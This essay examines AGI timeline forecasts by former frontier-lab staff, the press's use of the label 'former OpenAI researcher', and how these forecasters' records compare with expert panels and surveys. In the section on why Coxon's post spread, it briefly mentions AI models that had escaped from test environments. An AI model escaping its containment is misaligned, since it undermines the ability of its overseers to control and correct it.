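Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in early 2025 and raised about $2 billion that year. She hasn't publicly tied the company to a date for AGI. Its first product, Tinker, helps researchers adapt existing models. That business needs customers who still want to adapt models themselves, and it could do well for years without AGI. Murati's best-known dated forecast, made at OpenAI in June 2024, was that models would reach PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks in about a year and a half.

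Investors can back founders whose AGI forecasts differ. Daniel Gross co-founded Safe Superintelligence with Ilya Sutskever and invested in Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund, so his backing is little evidence that he agrees with either man's forecast.

### Nonprofits depend on donors

Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after he left OpenAI. It relies on donations and grants, and its small staff includes Lifland. Its income doesn't rise with the price of AI shares, but it still has an incentive to forecast short timelines. People who donate to such a group tend to worry about AI already, and forecasts of AGI in 2060 would give them less reason to hurry. A scenario set two years ahead also draws more readers than one set twenty years ahead.

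Concern for their reputation among other forecasters partly counteracts this. People such as titotal check the group's work, and colleagues respect those who admit mistakes. Reputation is a weaker check if the people whose respect matters most already expect AGI soon.

Until October 2024, Miles Brundage advised OpenAI on how ready it was for AGI. Soon after leaving, he predicted that within a few years AI would be able to do basically anything a person can do remotely on a computer. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that advocates independent audits of AI companies' safety claims. It had raised $7.5 million by then. AVERI benefits if people believe that powerful AI is risky and that companies shouldn't evaluate themselves, but the need for auditors doesn't depend on AGI arriving by a particular date.

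### Sincerity and accuracy

Former employees who keep their shares have a financial interest similar to Aschenbrenner's, because the shares will probably rise if investors come to believe that AGI is near. Coxon still has equity in OpenAI, so he could profit from his warnings about fast progress, though the ban he suggested could reduce the value of his shares. Kokotajlo had a clearer reason to stay silent, because refusing OpenAI's exit agreement could have cost him his equity.

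Giving up money is a costly signal of belief, one that somebody who didn't hold the belief would be unlikely to send. But it feels like a smaller sacrifice to a person who thinks AI may kill everyone, or make savings irrelevant, within a few years than to one who is saving for retirement in 2060. Aschenbrenner expected AGI at a similar date but drew the opposite conclusion about money. He told Patel that "capital will really matter" in the decade after AGI, and he set out to acquire it. Both men acted as sincere believers would, but neither choice shows whether the 2027 forecast is right.

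The size of a bet has the same limitation, because it depends on how confident the bettor is, whether or not that confidence is justified. Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, joked to The Free Press that one should never "go full Kelly". The Kelly criterion is a formula for choosing how much to bet if you want your money to grow as fast as possible in the long run. When a win pays as much as a loss costs, the share of your money to bet is twice your chance of winning, minus one. A gambler who believes that chance is 75% bets half their money each time. If the true chance is 55%, they will win more often than they lose, but their money will still shrink by about 8.5% per bet in the long run.

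A forecaster who publishes a date that hurts their own interests gives better evidence of honesty than one who bets heavily on a forecast. The AI Futures Project did this in December 2025, when it moved its dates later. Aschenbrenner would do the same if he told investors that AGI was further off while asking them for money. In his letter, he expects Claude to have automated half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027, so he may face that choice then.

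## How the press uses the label "former OpenAI researcher"

Journalists often introduce former staff by the job they left, whatever they do now. In July 2026, more than two years after Kokotajlo quit, Axios' *First look* (2026) described him as "a former OpenAI researcher" in a story about his group's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Readers learn from this label that he has worked at a frontier lab and probably knows something about how one operates, but not what he did there, how long he stayed, when he left, or whether his forecast draws on anything he saw.

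The label "former OpenAI researcher" can cover people who did very different jobs: Kokotajlo worked on policy, Coxon trained models, and Sutskever was chief scientist. It also applies equally to someone who left last week and to Christiano, who left in January 2021. Headline writers have little room for these differences, and they often shorten the forecast too.

### The June 2024 letter

*Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) covered *A Right to Warn* for Time on the day the letter came out. The article's summary correctly attributes the letter to "current and former employees", but the headline omits "former". Eight of the 13 signers had left, including six of the seven who gave their names. Readers of the headline would probably assume that most of the signers still saw what happened inside the companies every day.

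The headline also made the complaint sound more specific than it was, because the signers didn't reveal any particular danger that OpenAI or Google DeepMind had hidden.

### "Delayed" forecasts in January 2026

In January 2026 several outlets covered the AI Futures Project's new model, which gave later dates than *AI 2027*. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a Guardian article, begins by saying that Kokotajlo "has rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The same sentence then says that he expects AI to take longer to code autonomously, which is very different from human extinction. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) included the line "Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End". Inc's headline began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". Kokotajlo had not predicted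 that, since *AI 2027* has two endings and people survive in one of them.

On 27 January Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They wrote that they had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027 and had stressed their uncertainty several times in the AI 2027 scenario. They listed articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror that contained substantial errors.

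Most of these outlets had compared two different kinds of number. The old date, 2027, was the year the authors had considered most likely. The new dates came from running the model with every estimate set to its median. The model's website also showed results based on Lifland's estimates by default, and reporters took them for Kokotajlo's. TechCentral.ie, for example, reported that autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. Comparing each man's median for AGI with his own earlier median gives much smaller changes:

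| | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, as the press reported it | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3½ years |

The reports were right that Kokotajlo had moved his date later, but they made the change look almost three times as large as it was. Lifland and colleagues accepted some of the blame, because they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new most likely year prominently. They switched the website to Kokotajlo's estimates and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. Distinguishing the median from the most likely year still didn't come naturally to them. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview from August, Lifland said the scenario showed what the authors thought most likely,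 then added that one could debate whether that meant "the median or the mode or whatever".

Earlier headlines had also made the revision look like a retreat. The New York Times ran Douthat's (2025) interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, also under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", although Kokotajlo's median was already 2028. Anyone who had taken that headline as his firm prediction would naturally conclude in January that he had backed down.

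The label doesn't show whether working at OpenAI changed Kokotajlo's mind, but the correction also includes a history of his forecasts, which helps with that question. His median for AGI was 2029 before he joined and 2027 by December 2022. However, the AI Futures Project gives both early 2022 and late 2022 as the time he joined, so he may have had most of a year's access before he changed his forecast, or hardly any. OpenAI also released ChatGPT in November 2022, and anybody could have shortened their timeline after trying it. The dates alone therefore can't show whether inside knowledge moved his forecast.

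### An old revision becomes news in October

On 12 October 2026, Voss (2026) repeated the January story for Auton AI News. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* said that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January. Both years are wrong. The article later gives 2034 as Kokotajlo's date for superintelligence, which contradicts the headline about which milestone had moved. By then, the authors' correction had been online for more than eight months.

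The forecast was also out of date. Voss reported that Kokotajlo expected autonomous coding systems in the early 2030s. But in April and again in August, Kokotajlo had moved his dates earlier, and his August median for the Automated Coder was November 2027. Four weeks after the article appeared, he and his coauthors forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

Voss had recent information about AI models, including a benchmark record that GPT-6 Astra set in September. Much of the rest was older, though Voss gave the dates. The article cites a 2024 comment by the AI researcher François Chollet, a January 2025 remark by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and a March 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers. In that survey, 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

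Voss wrote that Kokotajlo "isn't alone in that reassessment", but Chollet and Marcus are long-standing sceptics who had nothing to reassess. A former OpenAI researcher who had come round to their view would be more newsworthy than another sceptic, which is presumably why the headline featured him. By October, Kokotajlo was moving away from their view.

### How a report about colleagues became Coxon's prediction

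In his best-known post, Coxon wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Over the next two days, journalists combined this with two other statements:

| Who said it | What might happen | Chance | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, describing people who build AI | AI kills everyone | "Could" | End of the decade |
| Hubinger, speaking for himself | AI kills everyone | More than 10% | Within ten years |
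| Coxon, speaking for himself on CNN | AI starts to improve itself | A very real possibility | 2027 or 2028 |

The Associated Press story that Fortune ran was more cautious than the post, attributing the belief to "some" of the people working on AI. Italiano (2026), in *Top Anthropic Researcher Quits Over AI Safety Fears*, also attributed the belief to the labs. But the headlines of Welch (2026), *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, and The Yeshiva World's *Former OpenAI And Anthropic Researcher Says AI Could “Kill Us All”* present the warning as Coxon's own. The text of the Yeshiva World article attributes the belief to AI developers, though it calls him Jacob Cookson throughout.

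Some headlines also changed the deadline. *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026) puts quotation marks around words that Coxon didn't write and changes his deadline from roughly four years to ten. *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) attributes Hubinger's deadline to Coxon. *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) combines Hubinger's probability with the deadline from Coxon's post, a forecast that neither man had made. The article under that headline reports both statements correctly.

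Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon's post at length but summarizes three researchers as warning about "this decade", when one of them, Hubinger, had written "within the next decade". A CNN wire story carried by the television station KEYT makes a worse mistake, reporting that Hubinger put the chance of extinction "under 10%".

An i24NEWS headline has Coxon warning that "the scenario in which we all die is coming soon", which presents a possibility as a certainty. In the interview that the article quotes, Coxon said there was a real possibility that AI would begin to improve itself in the next year or two. That would start a phase in which, according to Hubinger, there is a chance that everyone could die. Coxon described this phase, rather than everyone's death, as coming soon. Marcus (2026), a critic, also overstated the claim. The headline of *No,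 Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* rejects a prediction that people *will* be dead by 2030, which Coxon hadn't made.

Coxon does fear extinction, so these headlines get his general attitude right, but they misrepresent his evidence, which was mainly about what his colleagues believe. Marcus separated what Coxon could testify to from what lay outside his expertise. He complained that the media rarely do this, but he didn't count any articles to support the claim.

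Outlets also described Coxon's job differently. Within two days, Italiano called him a "top" researcher, i24NEWS a "senior" one and CNN a "relatively junior" one. Leong and i24NEWS called him a safety researcher, but he worked on pretraining. Common Dreams quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that he had joined Anthropic because it was known for its safety efforts, which may explain the confusion. Many headlines named Anthropic, where he had spent four months, but not OpenAI, where he had spent nearly three years and worked on projects including GPT-4o. Marcus had seen false claims about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic, which he attributed to people trying to discredit Coxon.

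The label was furthest from the evidence when it implied inside knowledge. The title of The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* suggests that he had witnessed something. In Time's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, Booth (2026) asked him what he had seen that made him leave. According to the reprint in The Bhutanese, he left because he had concluded that AI was speeding up and wasn't under control, not because of any single breakthrough. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* adds that Coxon acknowledged he wasn't revealing secrets about what the industry's leaders believe.

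### Do credentials explain the attention?

If readers judged warnings mainly by the speaker's seniority, Coxon's would have reached fewer people than earlier ones. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared three resignations announced on X:

| Speaker | Position | Date | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Led alignment work at OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
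| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic's safeguards team | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher at Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 100 million within days |

Leike was much more senior than Coxon and made a similar complaint, but his post had about a sixteenth of the views. Lichtenberg thinks the main difference was timing. Public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said building them rapidly was not a good thing. Coxon also attributed his reach to timing, but pointed to the AI models that had recently escaped from test environments.

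Lichtenberg's other explanation is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more people hear it. This can happen to true claims as easily as to false ones. It could also magnify the errors above, since someone who sees "by 2030" in five headlines may not realize that all five come from one post.

A current employee's endorsement probably helped Coxon's post spread. When Zeteo reproduced the posts, Hubinger's reply had 40.2 million views and the post he answered had 24.1 million. CNN reported that Coxon's post gained attention after Hubinger, whom it described as more senior, confirmed it. So readers may care more about whether a lab's current employees agree with a claim than about whether the person making it has left.

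None of these figures directly measures the label's effect. View counts measure how many times a post appeared on a screen, including the screens of people who thought it was nonsense. A proper test would give randomly chosen people the same forecast with different descriptions of the forecaster. One group would read that it came from "a former OpenAI researcher", another that it came from a policy researcher who left OpenAI two years ago, and a third would get no description. Each group would then rate how likely the forecast was to come true.

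### The case for the label

The label "former OpenAI researcher" is usually accurate and short enough for a headline. It is also relevant, because people who have worked at a frontier lab know things about such companies that most commentators don't. The alternatives are often worse. In January the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror all called Kokotajlo an "AI expert" in their headlines, which is more flattering and harder to check. Naming the former employer at least alerts readers to possible loyalties, grievances and shareholdings.

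Some journalists also reported details that the label leaves out. Axios, for example, explained which shares Coxon had given up and which he still held. Stanciuc warned that Coxon's argument was more specific than the usual summary of it, and pointed out that Hubinger's 10% was a personal estimate, not a company forecast or a measurement.

With about ten more words than the usual label, a reporter could introduce Kokotajlo as someone "who did policy research at OpenAI until 2024 and now runs a forecasting nonprofit", or Coxon as someone "who trained models at OpenAI for nearly three years and at Anthropic for four months". Saying whether the forecast rests on inside knowledge takes another sentence, and a reporter can often find out by asking, as Booth did.

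## How accurate former staff have been compared with other forecasters

AGI has not arrived yet, so nobody can compare former lab staff's predicted dates with the real one to see whether they forecast AI better than other people. Even when AGI arrives, it will be a single event, and checking whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate takes many forecasts. If a good forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them should happen.

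People can score shorter-range predictions about AI's test results, its use in research, and companies' revenue and computing power. Test results and revenue are the easiest to check. Companies publish little about their computing power, and estimates of how much AI speeds up research are very uncertain. A single METR study persuaded Lifland and colleagues that progress on this last measure was ahead of *AI 2027*'s predictions, not behind them.

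### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, took many of the forecasts in his October 2026 comparison from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute runs this panel and regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined it in August 2025, so he could score himself too. The table adds the Forecasting Research Institute's own figures for time horizons:

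| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most others lower | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026 | Todd 23%, each group's average well below that | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
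| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most said 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. He says readers should have assumed that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. At the same ratio, "AGI in two years" would mean two to six years, though nobody has tested the rule over periods that long. His finding about the leaders is the least precise part of the comparison, because somebody has to decide which of the chief executives' interview remarks count as forecasts, whereas panellists give numbers.

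Almost everyone underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, begun in December 2024. According to Todd, their median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those seven, on the equations for fluid flow.

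The panel's experts came only slightly closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. The median for 2027 was only 10%. Todd's estimate was 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to foresee this kind of progress, in a July 2025 forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

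These misses overlap a good deal because FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the Millennium problems all involve maths or programming, where companies can check a model's answers automatically and so train it more easily. Anyone who underestimated AI on one of them probably underestimated it on all three. Most forecasters did correctly predict that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

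Superforecasters also aren't always the most cautious group. The institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, and the median superforecaster said 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat top human forecasters on a benchmark by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

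*AI 2027* was bolder than most of these forecasts but still underestimated revenue. The scenario had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, or 70% more. On most other measures, progress has been slower than in the scenario. In August, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. Todd considers the scenario's record one of the most accurate of all. Its authors' median dates were later than the scenario's, so they should have expected progress to be somewhat slower than it described.

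### Did working at a lab help?

Among the nine best-known former staff, only Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo have published enough short-range numbers to score in any depth. Both forecast the technology well, but two people are too few to establish a pattern. Kokotajlo also worked in a team of five whose other members had never worked at a frontier lab, and one of them, Lifland, did much of the modelling.

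People also tend to remember the forecasts that came true. If 200 people had written detailed five-year forecasts of AI in 2021, and each had a 2% chance of a striking success through luck alone, about four would have succeeded, and people would now be discussing those four. Luck could therefore account for some of the reputation of *What 2026 looks like*, which Kokotajlo wrote before he joined OpenAI in any case. Luck is a weaker explanation for the reputation of *AI 2027*, which became famous before anyone knew how it would turn out. People can also remember forecasts because they failed, as with Hinton's about radiologists.

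A fairer test would compare former staff with people who also expect AGI soon but have never worked at a lab. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that comes close. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would be at the end of 2025. Most of them read the AI Digest newsletter or saw its posts on X. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 73% had some experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. A few may have worked at labs, but most were junior people with short timelines.

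| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
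| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Some respondents had an advantage on two of the tests because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model scored 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-bench Verified. The group still did very well on FrontierMath. Most of the expert panel, forecasting later in 2025, expected a lower score at the end of 2026 than these respondents had expected a year earlier.

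The survey respondents' record on test scores compares well with that of *AI 2027*. Both overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, as Lifland and Kokotajlo noted. *AI 2027* was much more accurate about 2025 revenue, but it came out more than two months after the survey closed, and the survey had given respondents a revenue figure that was already out of date. Dean and Lifland also helped to write *AI 2027*, so they could learn from the respondents' answers. Those advantages could account for the better revenue forecast even if Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI didn't help.

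Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who both built their careers outside the frontier labs, were among the survey's strongest performers, finishing third and 14th respectively. Cotra has found 2026 harder to predict. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) looks back at forecasts she made in mid-January. By early March, her estimate of the length of tasks AI would be able to complete with a 50% success rate already seemed clearly too low.

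People without lab experience have published short AGI timelines too. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who thought at least one company would claim to have built AGI "probably in 2026 or 2027". In November 2026 the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026) in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

The survey of 421 people also shows that short-range accuracy is little help in judging AGI dates. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about future test scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Erdil's AGI dates have been much later than Lifland's, mainly because Erdil thinks a high score is weaker evidence that AI can do real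 work.

### Why the expert panel gives later dates

In April and May 2026, the panel's median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and would be later without that assumption. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, so the experts' chance of AGI is 40% by 2050 (80% of 50%) and 60% by 2065 (80% of 75%). If it rises steadily between those years, it passes 50% in about 2058. This calculation treats the median answers as if one person had given them all.

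The institute's strict definition of AGI explains part of the gap between the panel and former staff. It even requires the system to be commercially available, and a lab could automate its own research well before it sold a system that met the definition. The institute also asked when most panellists would *agree* that AGI exists, which could be some time after it arrives. Such questions are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* contained an error about one of them, which titotal analysed and the institute corrected.

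The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated only by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that were better at every task could do every occupation. The 69-year difference therefore reflects how people respond to a question more than what they know about AI.

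*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys. It also warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. If that happened here, the respondents still underestimated progress over the past 18 months.

But the definition can't explain the whole gap, because the panel also expects slower progress on clearly defined measures. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's Mythos model could complete 3.1-hour tasks 80% of the time. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings. At the four-month doubling time Kokotajlo was using that spring, AI would get there before the end of 2026, while the median expert forecast 2030.

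The experts also disagree strongly with each other. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. Across all the panel's questions, Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

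### Combining a former employee's forecast with the panel's

A hypothetical former employee gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, a 90% chance by the end of 2032, and a 10% chance that it won't arrive this century. The 50% is the middle of the range that Lifland and colleagues gave in November for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, and the 90% is invented. The panel's experts give 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, without assuming that AGI arrives before 2100.

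Suppose too that both forecasts are about the same milestone, that they start from zero at the end of 2026, and that the chances rise steadily between the dates given. A reader can combine them by giving each one a weight and averaging the two probabilities for every date:

| Weight on the former employee | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | Combined median |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 2058 |
| 25% | 23% | 2049 |
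| 50% | 40% | 2033 |
| 75% | 57% | 2029 |
| 100% | 74% | 2027 |

Each extra 25 percentage points of weight given to the former employee adds 17 percentage points to the chance of AGI by the end of 2030. The median moves much less evenly, falling by 16 years as the weight rises from 25% to 50% but by only about four years from 50% to 75%. Readers who can't decide between weights of 25% and 50% will therefore struggle to name a median, but they can still put the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 between 23% and 40%, which may be enough to plan with.

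The weights should also change over time. If a reader starts with equal weights and AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, the former employee's weight should fall from 50% to about 30%, because the former employee gave that outcome a 42% chance and the panel gave it 97%. If AGI has arrived by then, the former employee's weight should rise to about 95%.
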